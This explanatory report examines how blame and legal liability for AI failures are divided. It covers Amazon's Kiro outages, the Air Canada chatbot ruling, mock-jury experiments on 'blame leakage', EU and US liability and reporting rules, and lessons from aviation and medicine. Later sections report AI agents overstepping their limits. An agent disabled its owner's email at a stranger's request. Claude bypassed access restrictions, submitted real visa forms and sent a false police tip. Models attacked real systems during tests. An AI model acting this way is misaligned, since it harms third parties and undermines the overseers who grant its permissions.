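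Neither explanation gives much attention to Amazon as the deployer. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", and the company had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Under the Path Model, a company has the duty and the capacity to prevent a tool's mistakes if it encourages the tool's use, can foresee the mistakes and can require a second approval. An individual engineer could have asked a colleague to check the change, but only Amazon could require everyone to do so. The company introduced peer review and staff training after the interruption.

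Amazon had a commercial reason to clear a product it sells, and some of its employees were sceptical of the push to use AI, so neither side was disinterested. The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. According to the newspaper, Amazon had described both incidents as user error, but the company later said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson then told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

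The argument resumed in March 2026 after outages on Amazon's shopping website. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note listed several contributing factors, including new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact.

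At least four things in this chain could have gone differently. Staff could have updated the wiki or kept the tool from reading it, the tool could have given better advice, the engineer could have checked that advice, and the company could have limited the effect of a single mistake. Calling the failure "user error" puts the blame on the engineer. Choosing what an AI tool may read is part of configuring it, but an outsider who heard only that a user had made a mistake would be unlikely to think of that choice.

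No survey has measured how readers of either side's account divided the blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI system far more when it chose the means itself, which is the detail that the newspaper included and Amazon's statement left out. Readers of the newspaper might therefore blame Kiro more than readers of Amazon's statement would, even if both groups accepted the same facts about permissions.

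### Owner, requester or deployer?

Amazon employed the engineer, built the tool and set the rules for using it. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, different people filled these roles. Each agent had an "owner", who configured it and could change or withdraw its permissions, but other people, called "non-owners", could also talk to it. The agent that disabled its email to protect a secret did so at a non-owner's request and without the owner's knowledge, and it wrecked the owner's email set-up.

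Shapira and colleagues list five parties that could be at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that acted, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers of the OpenClaw framework, and the provider that trained the model. They leave open whether responsibility should fall on the owner, the user who makes the request or the organisation that deploys the agent.

The owner is the obvious person to blame because they can restrict the agent in advance. People around the agents often assumed the owner was responsible. But the agents did not reliably put their owners' interests first, and in this case the owner was also the victim. An owner who leaves an agent open to strangers may deserve blame when it harms someone else. It is less clear that a stranger who talks the agent into destroying the owner's email should be excused because of the owner's settings.

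How much blame the requester deserves depends on what they knew and intended. Some of the researchers were deliberately trying to break the agents, which would put them on the intentional path in Malle's model. An ordinary user who asks an agent to keep something confidential could hardly expect it to disable a whole email program, so that user would be more like the wholesaler's sales assistant.

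The argument for holding the deploying organisation responsible is that owners cannot fix some of the problems. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. An owner can limit what the agent is able to do, but cannot make it recognise every false instruction. An organisation that knows this and still offers the agent to the public has taken a risk on everyone's behalf. It could reply that it warned owners to restrict access, and the question would then be whether an ordinary owner could understand and act on the warning.

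Even a single setting can be hard to assign to one party. When Shapira and colleagues list who might be responsible, they attribute the agent's unrestricted command-line access to the framework's developers. But when they describe their set-up, they present that access alongside the choices they made for their own project. If the research team granted the access, the responsibility moves from the developer to the deployer, even though the agent and its action stay the same.

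Shapira and colleagues recommend that builders and deployers at least state what human oversight an agent has or needs, what that oversight can achieve, and which failures it will miss. This would make some duties clear before a failure, though it would not settle who deserves blame. At AWS, such a statement could have specified who had to check a role's permissions before an engineer let Kiro use it.

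Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents interact. The agent that stored the outsider's "constitution" later shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had followed those rules and caused harm, its owner would have faced questions about instructions written by a stranger and delivered by someone else's agent.

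## Where does the blame go when the law cannot hold an AI system at fault?

Survey respondents can blame an AI system as much as they like, but a court cannot make it pay, because it is not a legal person. If people see fault in the system, a court has to ignore that fault or assign it to a person or a company.

### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied well before the deadline. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

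The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it is the tribunal's paraphrase. The tribunal said that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

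Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page, which would have moved the blame from the chatbot to the customer. The tribunal said that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

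The Air Canada case is a weak test of the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, because the airline gave no reasons for that position. But the airline's two arguments illustrate that when a deployer does not accept blame, the blame can stay with a machine that cannot pay or pass to the person who was harmed.

### How mock jurors blamed the AI system

Moffatt had only one possible defendant. In other cases, an American jury may have to assign a percentage of the fault to each of several parties. The AI system is never one of those parties, so real verdicts cannot show how much fault jurors would have given it or who received that share instead. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by having their 199 mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI system on the list and then without it.

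Each juror judged two of four stories about unintentional harm, and the victim lost $100,000 in every story. This produced 398 records, each containing one juror's answers about one story.

| Story | What happened | Did the deployer contribute to the harm? | Records that gave the AI system some fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trained on it and reproduced excerpts for strangers. The author lost a book deal. | Yes | 39.6% |
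| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business data from their shared server without asking. | Yes | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI system and other tools. A scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | No evidence of it | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on a safe AI-written diet and added his own advice to fast. His friend ignored a warning about kidney disease and ended up in hospital. | No | 9.5% |

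Before they began, the jurors learned a simplified version of the American test for negligence. A party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if someone could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm. The experiment then had three phases:

1. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
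2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed what each defendant might have to pay.

In the first phase, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two stories, and it received some fault in about a quarter of all records. Most jurors never blamed it, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed their bank-robbing AI system heavily. The difference may be partly because the jurors were trained to assign legal fault and had to divide a fixed total among the AI system and three other parties.

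The jurors who blamed the AI system disagreed about how separate it was from its deployer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave it 20% for reproducing the manuscript, but kept the share low because, in that juror's view, the deployer should have taught it not to. If the law cannot hold the AI system at fault, the first juror has much more fault to reassign than the second, and had not separately blamed the company.

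### Predicting the order of blame but not the amounts

Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to the yes-or-no questions to rank the human and corporate parties by the Path Model. Parties that did not cause the harm ranked lowest. Parties that caused it by accident came next, ranking higher if they had either the obligation or the capacity to prevent it, and higher still if they had both. Parties that caused it on purpose ranked highest.

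The ranking predicted the order of blame well. In the second phase, jurors gave the higher-ranked of two parties to an accident at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. The figure was 57.6% when the researchers shuffled each juror's percentages at random.

The model was much worse at predicting amounts. Two parties with identical answers should receive similar shares, but their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% after shuffling. About 45% of records had both the right order and similar shares for equal parties, while almost 80% had the right order.

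This makes the model less useful in court, because compensation depends on the amounts. The jurors also did not have to work out the facts, because each yes-or-no question came with a line of text that nearly stated the answer, such as that the husband could have phoned his wife before paying the ransom. The results are therefore better evidence of how people use facts about duty and capacity once they have them than of how they would establish those facts from conflicting testimony.

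### Two ways to measure blame leakage

In the second phase, the shares still had to add up to 100%, so any fault the AI system had received had to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when some of this fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure leakage against two baselines for the share the deployer should have received.

In the formulas below, V, D and U are the percentages of fault for the victim, deployer and user. The small numbers 1 and 2 mark the phase, and *a* is the AI system's percentage in the first phase.

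For absolute leakage, the baseline is that the deployer takes over the AI system's whole share and nobody else's share changes:

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

The two expressions are equal because any part of the AI system's share that the deployer does not take must go to the victim or the user.

For proportional leakage, the baseline is that all three parties grow by the same factor until they add up to 100%. The victim's baseline is V* = 100 × V₁ ÷ (100 − *a*), and the same formula gives D* and U*:

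proportional leakage = (V₂ − V*) + (U₂ − U*) = D* − D₂

Three of the jurors happened to give identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first phase: 10% for the author, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the editor who uploaded the novel, and 15% for the AI system. If the deployer absorbs the 15%, the new division is 10, 55 and 35. If everyone's share grows in proportion, it is about 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. The three jurors each did something different:

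| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Juror A moved the AI system's entire share to the deployer, so none of it went to the user or the victim. The proportional figure is negative because the deployer took more than its proportional part. Juror B thought the people and the company should share the responsibility, and raised all their shares proportionally. Juror C reduced the deployer's share by 10 points when its AI system was removed from the list, so the victim and the user together gained more fault than the AI system had originally been assigned.

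These differences would change how much the author recovers. If the law deducts the author's own share of the fault from the $100,000, the most he could recover is $90,000 under Juror A's division, $88,000 under Juror B's and $75,000 under Juror C's. If the editor also had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the author would get $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000, respectively.

### Why one measure gives 73% and the other 27%

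The jurors gave the AI system some fault in 97 records. Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of them, or 73%. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95, or 27%, after leaving out two records in which the AI system had all the fault, so there were no other shares to scale up. They ignored very small changes in both counts.

Most of the gap comes from people like Juror B, who scale up every share. This creates no proportional leakage, but it creates absolute leakage of *a* × (V₁ + U₁) ÷ (100 − *a*). For Juror B, that is 15 × 45 ÷ 85, or about 8 points. Scaling up avoids absolute leakage only if the juror had assigned no fault to either the victim or the user. Proportional leakage always implies absolute leakage, so about 45 of the 71 records had leakage only by the absolute measure.

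By either measure, the blame reached the user somewhat more often than the victim. Absolute leakage went only to the user in 31 records, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. For proportional leakage, the numbers were 13, 10 and 3.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI system's removal. No group of jurors divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list, so the experiment does not show how much people would have changed their answers anyway. The jurors saw their earlier answers on the screen, so it is unlikely that they had forgotten them.

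### Which measure suits which view of fairness

The absolute measure suits people who think a deployer should be held responsible for everything its AI system does. American law treats employers this way when an employee causes harm at work. In one Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the 60% threshold above which a single defendant can owe all the damages.

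Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company is liable for its human writers' mistakes but not for an AI system's, it has a reason to replace the writers even if the AI system is no better.

The proportional measure suits people who see the AI system as a separate wrongdoer that cannot pay. American courts and statutes often treat bankrupt defendants this way. In a California case with one insolvent defendant, the court scaled up the other two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

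One weakness of this comparison with bankruptcy is that a bankrupt defendant is usually independent of the other defendants, whereas a deployer chose to put the AI system into service and earns money from it. Proportional scaling also protects a deployer most when people blame the AI system instead of the company. If the juror who put 65% on the AI system and nothing on the company had scaled up the remaining shares, the victim and the user would have received all 65 points, and the proportional measure would have recorded no leakage.

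The absolute measure has the opposite problem, because it counts any increase in blame for the user or the victim as leakage, even a sensible one. A juror who learns that a machine cannot be at fault may reasonably conclude that the restaurant owner should have told it whose data was on the server, and the increase in the owner's share of blame would then be a correction rather than leakage.

In all four stories, the company that deployed the AI system had also developed it. The results therefore do not show how jurors would split the AI system's share between a developer and a separate business that configured it badly, as the garden-tool wholesaler did.

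### Do jurors adjust the fault to help the victim?

Under some American rules, a small change in someone's share of the fault can greatly change how much they pay or receive. A victim who bears even 1% of the fault gets nothing under contributory negligence. Joint and several liability can make a defendant with 1% of the fault pay everything the victim is owed, which matters when the other defendant has no money. Many states use milder versions of these rules that apply only when a party's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

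Jurors who know these rules could adjust their percentages to get the result they want. In the second phase, for example, jurors gave the victim in the data-loss story 41% of the fault on average. Some gave him 50% or more, which would leave him with nothing in a state with a 50% bar. In the third phase, about two-thirds of the jurors learned one of four rules with a threshold, and the rest learned only rules without one.

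Few jurors adjusted their findings in a way that changed the outcome. Those who knew about a threshold moved their findings across it in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), and nine of the ten changes favoured the victim. Those who did not know about it did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues combined them, knowing the rule made an outcome in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely, which was only just significant.

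The few who crossed a threshold did not mention the rule or its effect on the compensation in their explanations. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had told the editor his uploads would be safe, although this was not in the story.

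Real juries may do this more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than 50% of the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar compensation. That comparison is observational, so the states may have differed in other ways. But real jurors also see the injured person in person and discuss the verdict with one another.

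Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. If the user could not pay, the victim could collect the full compensation from the deployer, so the victim would not lose compensation when blame shifted to the user. The proposal would not help where blame shifted only to the victim, as it did in 23 records. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that it could burden small companies.

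The experiment's results are somewhat reassuring for a deployer worried that jurors would invent a little fault to reach its money. In 58 records, jurors who had found the deployer free of fault then learned about joint and several liability, and they raised its share above zero in only two. Both times they raised it to 10%, though, and even that share could make a blameless company pay all the damages.

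### Whom people blame and whom they expect to pay

People may want a party to pay more than its share of the blame suggests. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima and colleagues asked people about responsibility and legal damages for harm caused by machines. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the results, people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

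One possible reason is that companies have more money, but Hans, whose research on civil juries Nguyen and colleagues also cite, found no support for a simple version of this idea. The jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and were suspicious of people who sued companies. That suspicion could help explain why some of the mock jurors shifted the AI system's fault to the victim.

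Another argument for making companies pay does not depend on blame. In a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. On this reasoning, a developer could be the right party to pay for an AI failure even if the user had been more careless. A court's order to pay is therefore poor evidence of whom the public blames.

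### Three current legal answers

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, Google argued, among other things, that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected these arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". As in the Air Canada decision, the blame stayed with the company rather than shifting to the machine or the person who relied on it. Schneier leaves open whether the ruling will stand.

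Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law does not include the AI system or individual users in this division, and it creates no new way to put part of the liability on the person who sues.

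A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer had intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. A company that used a general-purpose chatbot to reject job applicants, against the developer's documentation, would therefore be responsible for that use itself. Some configurers could also count as developers, because the definition includes anyone who deliberately and substantially modifies a system so that it begins to influence such decisions.

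The Colorado law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts, with an exception for developers whose systems were misused. Nguyen and colleagues generally expect companies to settle liability by contract, but in these cases at least, the two companies cannot do so fully. The law does not expand joint and several liability, so a victim may still not be fully compensated if the more culpable company is bankrupt.

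The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, relies less on fault because its strict liability means an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was negligent. According to the European Parliament's summary, it extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. The claim therefore does not depend on how much of the fault was the AI system's, but it still requires a defective product.

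ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but is not liable in this way for lost money. These rules probably would not have helped any of the four victims in the mock-jury stories. Three lost only money or business data, and the fourth fell ill after fasting on a friend's advice, though the AI system's diet was safe.

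A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses what the withdrawal left unresolved and argues for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers were still divided over this in October 2026.

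These rules would probably do little to help the wholesaler's customer. Nobody discriminated against her, the missing warranty cost her money but did not injure her, and a ruling on search summaries has little to do with deleted records. She would have to rely on her contract or show that the wholesaler had been careless, as Moffatt did with Air Canada, and the wholesaler could reply that she should have kept her receipt.

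## Does the expectation of blame keep failures from being reported?

The wholesaler's customer can't claim anything until someone tells her what happened to her warranty. The sales assistant and the technician know the most about it, and both have reasons to keep quiet.

Blame could keep the failure out of the record in several ways. The assistant might say nothing because she expects her manager to blame her. She might blame her own vague request and not see a failure of the agent worth reporting. Or she might report it, but the wholesaler might record it as user error, as Amazon publicly did with the Kiro interruption, and later counts of AI failures would miss it. If she had never admitted to using the agent, her colleagues would not know to look for an AI failure.

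Blame can also lead people to report failures. Someone who blames the software has a reason to complain about it, and a technician who expects to be suspected may want to give his account first.

### Direct evidence on AI

None of the blame experiments described so far measured whether participants would report the failure. The closest evidence comes from incident records and from research on whether people admit to using AI.

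Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events involving medical devices with machine learning, all reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. About 93% of the events involved a problem with the device and 7% a problem with how someone used it, but the use problems were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient. Perhaps staff report their own misuse only when it has hurt someone. But misuse could also be rarer and more dangerous than device faults, and manufacturers, who file most of the reports, may hear more about faults than about misuse.

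There is better evidence that people have a reason to hide their use of AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, based on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and tasks from grading to graphic design. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People who knew AI well and frequently used it reacted the same way.

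Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making disclosure mandatory. Staff who are required to declare their use of AI therefore have the same reason to hide it. But the University of Arizona also published the researchers' warning that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their use of AI. Hiding it protects them only until someone finds out, and a failure makes that more likely.

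*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that only some kinds of disclosure reduced trust. All of this research concerns ordinary work, so it shows why people might hide their use of AI before anything goes wrong, but not what they do afterwards.

Many employees hide their use of AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. When such work contains an error, the employer will probably record it as a human mistake. Some of these employees may have wanted to get credit rather than avoid blame, but the effect on the incident record is the same.

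### What happened when aviation stopped punishing people

Aviation has much more experience with this problem. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a near miss risked punishment and exposure in the press. A new law then gave them confidentiality and immunity for events they reported promptly, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Within a year, annual reports to Denmark's air traffic control company rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network.

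Immunity may not explain the whole rise, because the law also made it an offence not to report. Many of the new reports probably concerned small events that nobody had bothered to report before. But a Dutch case also suggests that the threat of prosecution discourages reporting. After prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Schiphol airport, incident reports fell by about half, as Dekker describes in *Just Culture* (2007).

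In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff send safety reports to NASA instead of the authority that can punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

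These arrangements are examples of a just culture, a policy that separates honest error from recklessness so that people can report errors without being punished. At the wholesaler, such a policy would clearly protect the assistant. The technician is a harder case because he switched off the approval step on purpose. If colleagues had pressed him to stop the approval requests and nobody had explained the danger, a manager might treat this as a risky shortcut and retrain him. It would look reckless if he had left approvals off even after the agent had deleted the wrong records once.

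### What doctors and nurses leave out

Evidence from medicine suggests that fear is only part of the problem. *Reporting medical errors to improve patient safety* (Kaldjian et al., 2008) surveyed 338 doctors in American teaching hospitals. Of these, 73% said they would probably report a hypothetical error that caused minor harm, but only 17.8% had ever reported a real one. That gap overstates underreporting, since some of the doctors may never have made such an error. But 16.9% admitted leaving one unreported, which suggests that doctors who had made such an error left it unreported about as often as they reported it.

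Some of them may not have known what to do. Only 54.8% knew how to report an error, and 39.5% knew which errors to report.

A 2012 investigation by the inspector general of the US health department, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. According to administrators, staff had not considered about 62% of the events reportable. The remaining 25% or so were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

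If fear mainly makes people withhold events they know they should report, it could explain at most about three in ten of the unreported events. This figure is rough because administrators may not know when their staff are afraid, and someone who fears blame may be quick to decide that an event doesn't need reporting. Still, a hospital that removed all punishment might miss most of the harm.

More reports can also be a good sign. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from mistakes is easier said than done*, compared eight nursing teams and found that the better-led ones had more recorded medication errors. Those teams seem to have been more willing to talk about errors, while nurses in some other teams feared punishment. Eight teams is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to judge a company's AI by its number of incident reports, since a company with none may have careful staff or staff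 who are afraid to report failures.

### How far the lessons transfer to AI

The lessons should apply best to employees who use or configure AI systems. Like controllers and nurses, they see problems that their managers do not, and they depend on those managers for their jobs. A confidential channel could be more useful in AI than in medicine, because thousands of deployers may use the same model, and one report of dangerous behavior could warn them all.

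Recognising the failure is harder, however. A controller can see on the radar that two aircraft have come too close, but the sales assistant saw a tidy customer list and no sign of trouble until a customer called a week later. A promise of immunity would have achieved nothing without a check that compared the list before and after.

The case for protecting companies is weaker. A just culture protects individuals who make mistakes in a system they did not design, and leaves the organisation responsible for that system. AI developers choose the design and earn money from it. Developers may still hide failures if they expect lawsuits and fines, so limited protection could bring in more reports, but it would make it harder for victims to sue and for regulators to impose fines.

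### Who has to report

Few rules require anyone to report an AI failure, and they mostly apply to the companies that make the systems. Three prominent ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 on the most powerful AI models, and a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
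|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Certain deaths or injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer to escape its controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
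| NHTSA order, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | A crash that meets the order's criteria, with the system in use during the 30 seconds before it | 5 days for the most serious crashes |

The European duty is not yet in full effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

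Under Article 73, a provider (roughly, the developer) must report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that blames the user might conclude that no such link exists. The Act makes that conclusion harder to reach by including harm that a system causes "indirectly", which should cover a doctor who acts on a wrong AI diagnosis. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. This should preserve evidence of how the system was configured. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities.

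California requires less detail. The developer must give the date and a plain description of the event, and say why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of these items requires the developer to say who set the permissions or whether a human approved the action, although it could include that in the description.

The crash order is the least vulnerable to disputes about blame. If the system was in use in the 30 seconds before a qualifying crash, the company must report the crash, even if it thinks the driver was entirely at fault. This includes cases in which the car handed control back just before the impact. The form has fields for the system's version, the type of driver or operator, and whether the car was within the conditions its makers had designed it for. A company still has to learn about a crash before it can report it, which is easier when the car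 sends data back to the company.

An AI agent that deletes warranties would probably escape all three rules. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting of incidents, because hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already in circulation and people can run open models on their own machines. In those cases, there may be no developer watching who could file a report.

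### Anthropic reports on itself

Developers sometimes publish failures without waiting for a rule to require it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token.
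- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This limits what outsiders can learn from the cases, including how much of each failure came from the model and how much from its set-up.

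*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. It had gone to spam and never reached homicide detectives. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

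Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those 81 days. Fear of blame could have affected only the last nine, unless it had also discouraged the company from looking. The case is therefore more like the hospital events that staff did not recognise than the near misses that controllers knew about but did not report.

The configuration was part of the cause. Claude was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic had both built the model and run the test, so it had no separate deployer or user to blame. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

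An earlier set of incidents shows what a report can miss if it names only one cause. Several Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the attacks to a misconfiguration. The test told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly left it connected. Anthropic also called the models' actions misaligned in its own assessment. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. If Anthropic had recorded only the misconfiguration, it would have fixed the connection and missed the problem with the model.

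### Threats, then leniency

The US government first responded to the October disclosures with a warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders of a new White House task force told AI companies they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They planned a system for companies to report incidents, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

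A month later the task force changed its approach. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an anonymous official's account of a closed White House meeting where task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months. The task force officials argued that the old standards for taking action might be discouraging companies from sharing important information.

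This applies the aviation argument to companies, and the same objection holds, since leniency could protect a careless developer as well as an honest one. The American and Danish aviation schemes both exclude serious misconduct, and a similar exclusion here would keep more of the deterrent. The leniency would also bind only federal agencies. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI that same month over 80 loss-of-control incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had published six incidents in September, along with the framework. Other developers might disclose less if they came to think voluntary reports supply the evidence for such lawsuits.

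Disclosure can also prompt other companies to look for similar failures. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms. Some companies may have already known about their incidents without reporting them, and others may never have checked.

### Using blame as information

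If developers and users leave so much out, public complaints might fill some of the gap. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose treating blame as data about a "socio-technical" failure, meaning one that involves both the technology and the people and institutions around it. Many scholars dismiss blame for an AI system as scapegoating that protects the people in charge. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but think the way people blame it contains clues about what went wrong. They sort these complaints into three categories:

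| Category | Typical complaint | What it may point to | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | A system that people cannot understand | Better explanations and transparency |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | A design that took authority away from people | Real human oversight |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | A breach of moral or safety norms | A review of the rules for using the system, as well as technical fixes |

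The main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, knew that 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong, and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. A patient's complaint that nobody could overrule the algorithm would fall under diminished control, and investigators could then check whether the reviewers ever overruled it.

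The categories could help an organisation decide where to look first, but Killoran and Park do not test whether the categories lead investigators to the right cause. In experiments, people blamed a car's owner more when the car had a manual mode that nobody had time to use, and they blamed a robot more when its description made it seem more intelligent. Complaints may therefore reflect how a company presented its product as much as how the product failed.

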